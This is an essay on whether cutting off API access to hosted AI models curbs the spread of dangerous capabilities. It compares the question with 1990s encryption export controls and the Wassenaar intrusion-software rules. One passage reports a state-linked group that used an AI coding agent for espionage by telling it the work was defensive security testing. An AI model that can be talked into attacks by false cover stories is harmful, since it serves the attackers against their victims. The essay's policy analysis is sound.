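# Can Cutting Off API Access Stop Dangerous AI Capabilities from Spreading?

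## What cutting off API access does, and what would count as success

Access revocation means withdrawing an AI model from people who could previously use it. It is possible because developers keep their most capable commercial models on servers they own or rent. Customers reach these hosted models over the internet, either in an app such as a chatbot or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive the answers. The developer can cut off a customer, a country or the whole world within hours, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so.

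The US Commerce Department gave such an order in June 2026, telling Anthropic, the American company behind Claude, to suspend all foreign access to its two newest models. Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The usual justification for cutting off access is that someone could use the model to do harm. In 2026 the main worry is that people could use it to find and exploit software flaws, though its potential to help make biological weapons is also an ongoing worry. Whether a cut-off keeps these capabilities from spreading depends on what alternatives the excluded user can get, and how soon.

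### What a provider controls

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others host the model themselves, keeping the file and selling only the use of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Shevlane sees hosting as a way to provide the tool while keeping the file, and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

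A provider can intervene at several points when customers use a hosted model. It can vet customers when they open an account. The customer's software sends text with a key that identifies the account. The provider checks the key, may run the text through an automatic filter, feeds it to the model, and may filter the answer before returning it. It can also limit the number of requests per account, keep a record of them, and block accounts that break the rules. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), a catalogue for people who write AI standards, includes this kind of monitored and revocable access among its recommended measures. OpenAI provided this kind of access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It forbade spam, allowed keyword extraction, and judged uses such as social media posts case by case, and it could change these rules at any time.

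The provider sees the requests, the answers and the account, but not who is really behind the account or what happens to an answer after it is sent. If the customer has built an app on top of the model, the people asking the questions are the customer's users, who are one step further from the provider.

Providers can detect serious misuse by monitoring how their models are used. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the operators had told the model the work was defensive security testing. Anthropic could detect the group because it was using the model through Anthropic's service. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record of its use with anyone else.

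Revoking API access prevents future use, but customers keep what they already have, such as an explanation of a software flaw, a finished piece of code or a few hundred thousand saved answers. Published weights cannot be recalled either. Shevlane notes that people who share information cannot later take it back, and that those who receive it can pass it on. Withholding part of a published model does not help much. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

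Machines are easier to control than files because someone has to make and ship them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Knowledge is the hardest to control. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

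A cut-off acts on the service alone. The excluded user's files, chips and know-how are all still there the next morning.

### Exports without a shipment

Dual-use goods have ordinary civilian uses but can also serve a weapons programme or an attack. Biologists need machines that synthesise DNA, for example, but a terrorist might also want one. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before supplying such goods to certain countries or people. They have long covered software and technical data as well as physical goods. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for dual-use exports.

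Under its rules, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has in effect exported it to the country the foreigner comes from (a "deemed export"), so a control can reach a developer's own foreign engineers. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule.

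Nobody has settled what a company exports when a foreigner sends a question to a hosted model. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its outputs, and access to it. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would apply to foreign employees and not to ordinary customers. Some outputs, such as material that helps with a cyberattack, arguably count as technology too. The access itself could also be the export, although US controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to such use.

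Nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy, is the broader policy of stopping or delaying the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. Export control is one way to do this, and licensing developers and banning open-weight releases would be others.

Any export control is weaker if the buyer can get the item, or something as good, from a supplier outside the control, a problem known as foreign availability. People disagree about how much this should count for AI. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. The argument for the first test is that controlling what everyone already has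 does considerable harm to American firms and their allies and denies an adversary almost nothing. The argument for the second is that no government can take back a capability once it has been exported, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

Hoefer finds the second argument stronger than its critics admit. But it no longer applies once an equivalent model is on sale elsewhere, because the irreversible step has already happened and acting quickly gains nothing. Hoefer also expects agencies to drift towards the capability test because they can apply it by examining one model, while the other test requires current knowledge of every rival model in the world.

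### Aims and targets

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" about the goal of American controls on chip exports. She also said that their supporters had not needed a clear idea of how to tell whether the controls were succeeding. The goal of an AI cut-off can easily be left just as vague, because "stopping the spread" can mean different things.

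Success can mean denying the capability permanently. The closest precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Even though these weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, that effort took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, as computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

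A more modest aim is delay, which has value if somebody uses the time. An even more modest aim is to raise the cost. An attacker who has to go through a reseller, or rent chips and run an open-weight model, pays more and takes more risks. How much that matters depends on the starting price. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt by an AI model at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 (quoted by Woodward and Rogoyski). An attempt would still be cheap at three times that price, but tripling the price would be a serious nuisance for a rival developer that wants millions of answers.

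The targets differ as much as the aims. The intelligence service of a rival state has money, patience and front companies, and may have a model of its own. AI developers in the same country are mostly known businesses with something to lose from open lawbreaking, which is why Scher treats established developers and covert state projects as separate threats. These developers may want a foreign model to write code, to measure their own products against, or to train on. Criminals rarely need the best model, only one good enough for the job, and few of them could train one. States and criminals can also have conflicting interests. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, some of the American and Chinese delegates to a dialogue run since 2019 by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University explore whether their governments could work together against misuse by such groups. A policy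 that treats "China" as a single target leaves no room for that cooperation.

Ordinary foreign users are by far the largest group. A cut-off by nationality affects them first, even though they are not its target. In June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning.

### Measuring the delay

For one actor and one capability, the delay that a cut-off gains is the time until the fastest remaining route delivers that capability. Five routes usually matter: another supplier, disguised access to the same model, an open-weight model, distillation (training a model of one's own on the hosted model's answers), and independent development. Let T1 be the time that the first route takes, counted from the day of the cut-off, T2 the time for the second, and so on through all n routes. The delay is then

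D = min(T1, ..., Tn)

A route counts as working if it gives the actor the capability at the level they need, even if the model is different or less pleasant to use.

In an invented example, a state-backed hacking group has five routes to a capability after losing API access. Another supplier will have an equivalent model in eight months, and an open-weight one will appear in six. Distillation from answers the group has saved would take four months, and independent development would take two years. A reseller offers disguised access in ten days. D is the shortest of these times, ten days, and denial would be permanent only if every T were infinite. If the provider shuts out every reseller for good, D rises only to four months, because distillation is then the fastest route. Lengthening the group's own development from two years to five doesn't change D. If the group can already buy an equivalent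 model elsewhere, T1 is zero and so is D, whatever the other four figures are.

In practice the T's are guesses, and the expected minimum of several uncertain times tends to be lower than the expected value of any one of them. Suppose there are two independent routes, each equally likely to take two months or ten. Either one alone takes six months on average. The actor waits ten months only if both routes are slow, which has a probability of one in four. Otherwise the wait is two months, so the expected delay is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 months.

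A cut-off can also lengthen the T's. A rival developer that loses access to a hosted model loses a coding assistant and a source of training data, so distillation and independent development may both take longer. If that developer publishes its weights, as Moonshot and Alibaba in China do, its next open-weight model may also come later, which would increase T3 for everyone waiting for it, including criminals who were never cut off. This is probably the best argument for cutting off developers in particular, but slowing them raises D only where one of the slowed routes was the fastest to begin with.

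Other effects run the opposite way. Drawing on political scientists' work on states that exploit their control of global networks, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion gives customers a reason to leave. The revenue then goes to rival suppliers, and T1 may shrink. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves people to unmonitored channels. His evidence is indirect. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned, and an American prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled chips. Both show that people get around bans, but not how many give up.

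D measures only time, so expense and the risk of detection need separate entries. Disguised access might arrive within days but still be too expensive or too easily detected at the volume a developer wants. The formula also applies to people the cut-off was not meant to stop, and for them a long D is a harm. A hospital's security team, for example, will not buy disguised access from a reseller, so its minimum is taken over fewer routes than an attacker's. If the T's are the same for both, the team waits at least as long as the attacker, and it can be without a model for months when the attacker is without one for only a week.

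### The dispute over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes an unusually explicit case for nonproliferation in AI. It warns that terrorists and other rogue actors could use advanced AI for catastrophic attacks. To prevent this, it proposes three measures: tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models themselves. It addresses rivalry between great powers separately, proposing mutual deterrence by sabotage. The three measures don't include cutting off foreign customers. However, hosting a model instead of publishing its weights supports the plan, because a developer can't secure published weights or keep users from removing the safeguards.

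The strongest argument in favour is irreversibility. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that authorities have to act before weights or key algorithmic insights reach malicious actors, because stopping their use afterwards is very hard. It rates structured access as technically ready to use, but not most ways of controlling chips remotely. Belfield adds that training the best models takes enormous, visible computing centres, and that only five to ten companies need watching. He assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and accepts that large algorithmic improvements would weaken his case.

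Toner accepts nearly all of the premises but rejects the conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best model at a given moment, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, while reaching a fixed level gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has done it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, so a regime to contain it has to monitor more and more people with less and less effect. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

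Gomes cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. This supports her argument, but it covers only the cost of using a finished model. The cost of training one has not fallen nearly as fast, which matters for a state that wants to build its own model but hardly at all for a criminal who can download one.

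Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could use it to harden power grids, build the best models into defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related proposal to reduce the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread, because limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. Toner also favours limited measures to delay wide availability, and she wants earlier forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that the buffer starts sooner.

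In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave selected technology companies access so that they could get ahead of attackers before similar models spread. Holding a model back differs from revoking access later, because the chosen defenders have the model from the start and nobody else has built a business on it.

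Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they advise policymakers to reject nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost is trivial for a state. They also think that attempting nonproliferation does damage by concentrating the market, so that one flaw in a popular model exposes every product that relies on it, and by leaving society unprepared for when weights leak or training gets cheaper. They would focus instead on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, with defences spread over many places. For biological weapons, that means controlling access to materials and laboratory equipment, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

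The journalist Derek Thompson has objected that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would delay the spread of these abilities by a few months at most, and that enforcing them effectively would require controlling both open-weight models and API access. They point to automated bug-finding tools, which outperformed people for years, were free to download, and became a mainstay of defence.

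That precedent is only partly reassuring, because finding a flaw is quicker than repairing every system that has it. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and concede that the American government has done little about resilience so far. If a country gives up on restriction and then fails to invest in defence, it will have neither form of protection. Toner similarly acknowledges that if progress is very fast, the buffer may be too short for adaptation to work. She also excludes the danger of AI systems escaping human control from her argument, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI were on its way to an uncontrollable superintelligence.

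The critics are right that cutting off API access can't permanently keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. That would require T to be infinite on every route for every actor, and a cut-off closes at most one route. The two camps disagree less about temporary delay than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. The remaining question is whether D for the attacker is longer than the time defenders need to prepare. A cut-off by nationality affects both, because a security team in Paris or Seoul that loses the model will also take longer to find and fix flaws in its own systems.

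## US controls on encryption exports, 1976 to 2000

The United States restricted exports of encryption long before it restricted AI models. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the same program can protect a bank transfer or hide a hostile army's orders. American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home but needed the government's permission to sell it abroad. For most of the 1990s, that permission was easy to get only for versions weak enough to break.

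### The munitions list and the 40-bit limit

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the commercial market at that time as small. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. Academics and companies then worked on strong encryption, and anyone could read their results.

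The law still treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department kept it on the US Munitions List, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence. State could take as long as it liked over an application and did not have to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent elsewhere, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which ran the list for dual-use goods, had to decide within 120 days and consider foreign availability. Software companies therefore had good reason to want their products on Commerce's list.

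The National Research Council study, which drew on conversations with senior officials, identified two purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption. The other was to monitor the industry by requiring companies that wanted a licence to show the government what their products could do. Senior intelligence officials did not expect to deny foreigners encryption for ever. They accepted that they would be able to read less and less of the world's traffic, but wanted to delay this.

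In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market software could move to Commerce's list if it used RC2 or RC4 with 40-bit keys. Both ciphers came from the American firm RSA Data Security. The committee looked for an analytical basis for the number 40, found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Products made only for banking could use encryption of any strength, and American-owned firms abroad could usually get a licence for stronger encryption than 40 bits.

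A key of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2^n possible keys, and someone who doesn't have the right one can try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A machine that tests 100 million keys a second can try them all in roughly three hours, and on average it finds the right one in half that time. Each extra bit doubles the time. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), takes 2^16 times as long as a 40-bit key, or about 23 years on the same machine. A 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as long as a 40-bit key, or about 10^23 years. A thousand such machines would break the 56-bit key in just over a week, but would make no practical difference to the 128-bit one.

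Outsiders' computers in the mid-1990s were much slower than this, but they were fast enough to find a 40-bit key. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read an order form sent to Netscape's online shop in the browser's "secure" mode. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching just over half the possible keys. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second.

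### PGP, the Clipper chip and the courts

Licensing works best on companies that sell a product. It was less suited to Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred others, but it would not have recovered the copies already abroad.

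Officials also had trouble deciding what form of encryption counted as a weapon. In 1994 they ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete encryption programs could leave the country freely. When Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked about the same programs on a diskette, they told him the diskette was a defence article and needed a licence. PGP's supporters later used this distinction by printing the program's source code as a book and shipping it abroad, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

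The Clinton administration tried to allow strong encryption while ensuring that the government could get the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority to listen in. The chip found few buyers, and foreign buyers had an obvious reason to avoid it. Tech Monitor reported that the National Research Council committee opposed aggressively promoting escrow right away but thought some pilot projects were worth running. The committee's main recommendation was that the government encourage the widespread use of cryptography.

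The administration then used the export rules to promote escrow. In August 1995 it offered to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to Commerce's list if the keys were "properly escrowed". In late 1996 it transferred authority over non-military encryption to Commerce. As the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains, companies could export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a built-in backup way to decrypt data. This offer was to last two years.

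*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the 1996 transfer to a realisation that nobody could contain published mathematics. The terms of the transfer don't really fit that account, because the government was still limiting key lengths and permitting exports in exchange for a way to read the messages.

Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, was challenging the rules in court. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish the program. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment therefore protects its publication. A federal district court agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of the three judges who heard the government's appeal. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel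 could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein never got a lasting appellate ruling against the controls. The transfer to Commerce had not ended the legal risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* discusses First Amendment challenges to the regulations under both the arms export law and the dual-use law.

Congress also applied pressure. In 1999 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to ease encryption exports, but the bill went no further. The administration announced its own change of policy that September and published the new rules on 14 January 2000. The rules relaxed the controls substantially but did not abolish them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from the agency that later became BIS, describes a system in which the government reviewed a product before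 its first sale and exporters reported their sales afterwards. The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

### Foreign products and offshore development

Opponents of the controls argued throughout the decade that foreigners could get strong encryption without American help. To show this, the American security company Trusted Information Systems began counting encryption products in 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries.

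Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, updated the survey at George Washington University and found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain (139) and Germany (104) had the most. At least 167 used ciphers that support longer keys than DES. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, expected foreign developers to gain further opportunities as the patents on strong American ciphers expired.

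There are reasons to be cautious about these counts. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and one of the survey's main authors worked for an American security vendor. The counts also do not measure how many people used the products. Some of the growth between the two surveys may reflect a better search, since the researchers were mainly looking for products that the earlier list had missed. Mexico's count rose from one to six because they found five products from a single company.

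The quality of foreign products also varied. When the National Research Council committee read the brochures and manuals of several, it found a British product that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the vendor. But it had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours. Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average. A foreign buyer who knew what to look for could therefore get strong encryption without delay, despite the controls.

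Some foreign firms built businesses by selling stronger encryption than American firms could export. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than the exported Netscape and Microsoft browsers provided. A US government advisory subcommittee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, reported in 1998 that Brokat had 50 per cent of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American firms were also losing the other business that came with it. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that sent web traffic through its own 128-bit software, so a bank's customers could have a strong connection while still using an American browser limited to 40 bits.

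American buyers went to foreign suppliers too. Data Fellows, a Finnish firm that sold encryption and anti-virus software, listed NASA and the US Air Force among its customers. The advisory subcommittee also found that the administration's insistence on key recovery had damaged the reputation of American products. Foreign governments and local security firms often told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government.

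American companies could also have the work done abroad. The State Department and the NSA tried to limit this by claiming control even over software that contained no encryption, if it was designed to let users plug some in. Other routes were apparently legal. The National Research Council committee explained that a company could write a product without encryption and sell the source code to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and sell the result from its own country. The company could also work with an independent foreign partner that relied on published knowledge.

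RSA Data Security, whose ciphers were the basis of the 40-bit agreement, announced in early 1996 that it would help fund Chinese government scientists developing new encryption software. The committee thought this software might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export from the United States. In 1999 RSA opened a subsidiary in Australia, where local programmers wrote strong encryption outside American control. By then the controls were moving skilled work and some of its funding to other countries.

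### How much delay the controls gained

The controls were more effective than product counts can suggest. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, word processor or operating system, and in the 1990s those usually came from American companies. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States. A government study in January 1996 found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. The foreign products were mostly separate security tools, which were less convenient and less often used. The government could therefore keep strong encryption out of most ordinary messages by keeping it out of the standard American products.

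The National Research Council committee accepted this argument and concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of cryptography worldwide. But it pointed out that Americans, who could legally buy encryption of any strength, were not using much of it either. If people at home did without it by choice, some of the low use abroad must also have been by choice. The committee thought the controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both responsible.

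Comparing the two groups directly probably understates the effect of the export controls, because the controls also weakened the software Americans used. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in American shops and offered a 40-bit version that anyone could download. Far more Americans had the weak version because downloading was easier. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which users in the United States could replace if they knew about the option and took the trouble. Low use of strong encryption in the United States was therefore partly an effect of the export rules.

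The rules held back strong encryption in exported web browsers for at most about five years, from about 1995, when encrypted web connections came into wide use, to January 2000, when the government lifted most of the restrictions. The delay was shorter for customers of banks that bought from Brokat or Baltimore, though it was probably longer for people who kept using old software after 2000.

Five years is a long time for a control on software, but it mattered only if the control affected people whose messages the NSA wanted to read. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and the committee reported that some foreign targets were already using practically unbreakable systems. Smaller companies and poorer governments were less likely to build their own, and their messages could still be valuable to an intelligence agency. It is hard for outsiders to judge how valuable, because the NSA keeps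 its results secret. On the public evidence, the controls delayed strong encryption from becoming the default but did almost nothing to keep it from well-resourced states.

The same weak defaults left ordinary users less protected. One multinational company told the committee about a break-in at its customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the site did not easily qualify for the exception for American-controlled firms. The rules also affected tools they were supposed to exempt. Kerberos, a system for checking the identity of users, contained a small amount of code for keeping messages secret. Most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its encryption code to stay clear of the export rules, which made it harder to use for checking identity.

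### Weak ciphers that outlasted the rules

The protocols that encrypt web connections, SSL and its successor TLS, included "export" options that met the American limits. At the start of each connection, the browser and server are supposed to choose the strongest option they both support. After 2000 nobody needed the export options, but many servers continued to accept them so that old software would still work.

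In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a server requested the server's export option, which used a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this weak key even though they had requested a strong one. The key contains the product of two primes, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the key's secret part. By 2015 that took hours on rented computers. The attacker could then impersonate the website.

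Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), which used scans of the whole internet, reports that 36.7 per cent of servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted the export option on the day of the announcement. The figure was 26.3 per cent for all servers offering encrypted web connections, and 9.6 per cent for those at the million most popular domains. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to crack an export-grade key on the NSA's website.

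A second attack, Logjam, followed within months. It targeted the export version of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reported that 8.4 per cent of encrypted sites among the top million domains were vulnerable, along with 3.4 per cent of all servers with trusted certificates.

Most of the computation in this attack depends only on the prime number that a server uses, and two primes covered more than 92 per cent of the vulnerable servers. After a week of computation for one prime, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. The more common of the two came with Apache, a popular web server program, whose developers added it in 2005, five years after the government relaxed the rules.

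The export rules had weakened three kinds of encryption, and by 2016 all three had played a part in prominent attacks, according to the paper on one such attack, DROWN, quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's *DROWN Attack* (2016). Adrian concluded in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the regulations had weakened protocol design so badly that they harmed people using modern encryption.

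The percentages measure how many servers were exposed, not how many people were attacked. An attacker had to intercept the connection, so Virus Bulletin thought FREAK would suit state intelligence services better than ordinary criminals. Programmers who had left bugs in browsers and operators who had never turned off the old options were also partly at fault. Many operators acted once they knew, and a later Censys scan found that 6.5 per cent of servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable. But neither FREAK nor Logjam would have worked without the weak options, which existed because of the export rules.

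### Copied software and hosted models

The government could control an American company's sale of encryption software, but not the copies people made afterward. The National Research Council committee noted that one copy taken abroad could be used to make an unlimited number of others, and that a person could carry an algorithm across a border in their head. According to the opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, controls on AI will fail for the same reason, but that reason applies only to models whose weights have been published or stolen, because customers of a hosted model have no copy to pass on.

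The US government could not switch off PGP on a computer in Frankfurt, but it can cut users there off from a hosted model. This closes the route individuals used most to get around the encryption controls. The other main route, turning to a foreign supplier, remains open but is harder. Brokat could build its products on published ciphers, whereas a company that wants to rival the best hosted models needs expensive chips and knowledge that the leading developers do not publish.

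Under the 40-bit rule, a bank in Munich could still buy an American browser and add German software to make it secure. But a bank that loses access to a hosted model has no weaker version to build on unless the provider still offers one, so it has to find a replacement straight away.

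## International controls on intrusion software since 2013

The encryption controls of the 1990s were largely an American policy, but in 2013 a group of governments tried to control hacking tools together. They were mainly concerned about spyware, which secretly copies the data on a target's phone or computer and which private companies were selling to police and intelligence services around the world. Hacking tools were difficult to control because people who defend computers use many of the same tools and much of the same knowledge.

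### A shared list and national laws

The governments acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War body that had restricted trade with the Eastern bloc. It now has 42 members, including Russia, the United States and nearly all European Union countries, but not China or Israel.

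Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of items by consensus, usually each December, and each applies the list through its own law. The Arrangement's *About Us* page calls the decision to allow or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members tell each other about certain sales and refusals, but nobody can overrule a government that approves a bad sale. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American security organisation NTI, describes it as a voluntary association with no underlying treaty or formal way to enforce compliance.

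Consensus also means that one member can block a change. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Russia has vetoed several additions to the list, and a growing number of states have responded by adopting controls outside the Arrangement.

The 2013 entry on hacking tools had two steps, according to *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014). The first defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

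Under the second step, exporters would need a licence for systems, equipment and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technical information needed to develop it. The intrusion software itself stayed off the list. In a typical spyware sale, the entry therefore covered the console an officer uses to infect phones and collect the data, but not the program installed on the victim's phone.

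There were good reasons to leave that program out. Security companies constantly exchange samples of hostile software, and a traveller with an infected laptop would otherwise be exporting a controlled item. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) reports an assurance that the controls were not meant to cover exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. The definition also left out debuggers and other tools for taking programs apart to see how they work.

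### The American proposal of 2015

The European Union applied the entry from the end of 2014. In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, that was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally refuse a licence for any product that contained or supported a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Applicants would have to hand over the relevant source code on request.

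BIS said the draft covered penetration testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by breaking into them. The draft also covered unpublished research on how to exploit flaws, and it had no exemption for a company sending such material to its own staff abroad.

BIS received almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences because its engineers discussed flaws across borders in emails, bug reports and meetings. They asked for a standing exemption for anyone reporting a flaw to the manufacturer.

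Bratus (2015), a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, found that the draft covered a good deal of defensive work. Antivirus companies run captured malware inside a sealed environment called a sandbox to watch what it does. A sandbox is software specially designed to communicate with intrusion software, so it would need a licence. The same would apply to tools that automatically generate exploits to show a manufacturer which flaws in its products are dangerous. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, and under the deemed export rule a conversation with one of them about unpublished work could count as an export.

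Bratus also quoted a colleague's example of an American company whose foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. The head office owns the testing software but would have to wait, possibly for weeks, for a licence to send it, while attackers used the flaw. Bratus concluded that the rule would favour attackers, because defenders have to work across whole organisations and need automated tools to do it.

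Some of the objections overstated what the rule covered. Bratus listed Metasploit, a free testing program, among the tools at risk, but American export rules exempt publicly available software. That exemption protected researchers who published their tools, but it also meant the rule could not keep those tools from attackers.

### Renegotiation and the 2021 rule

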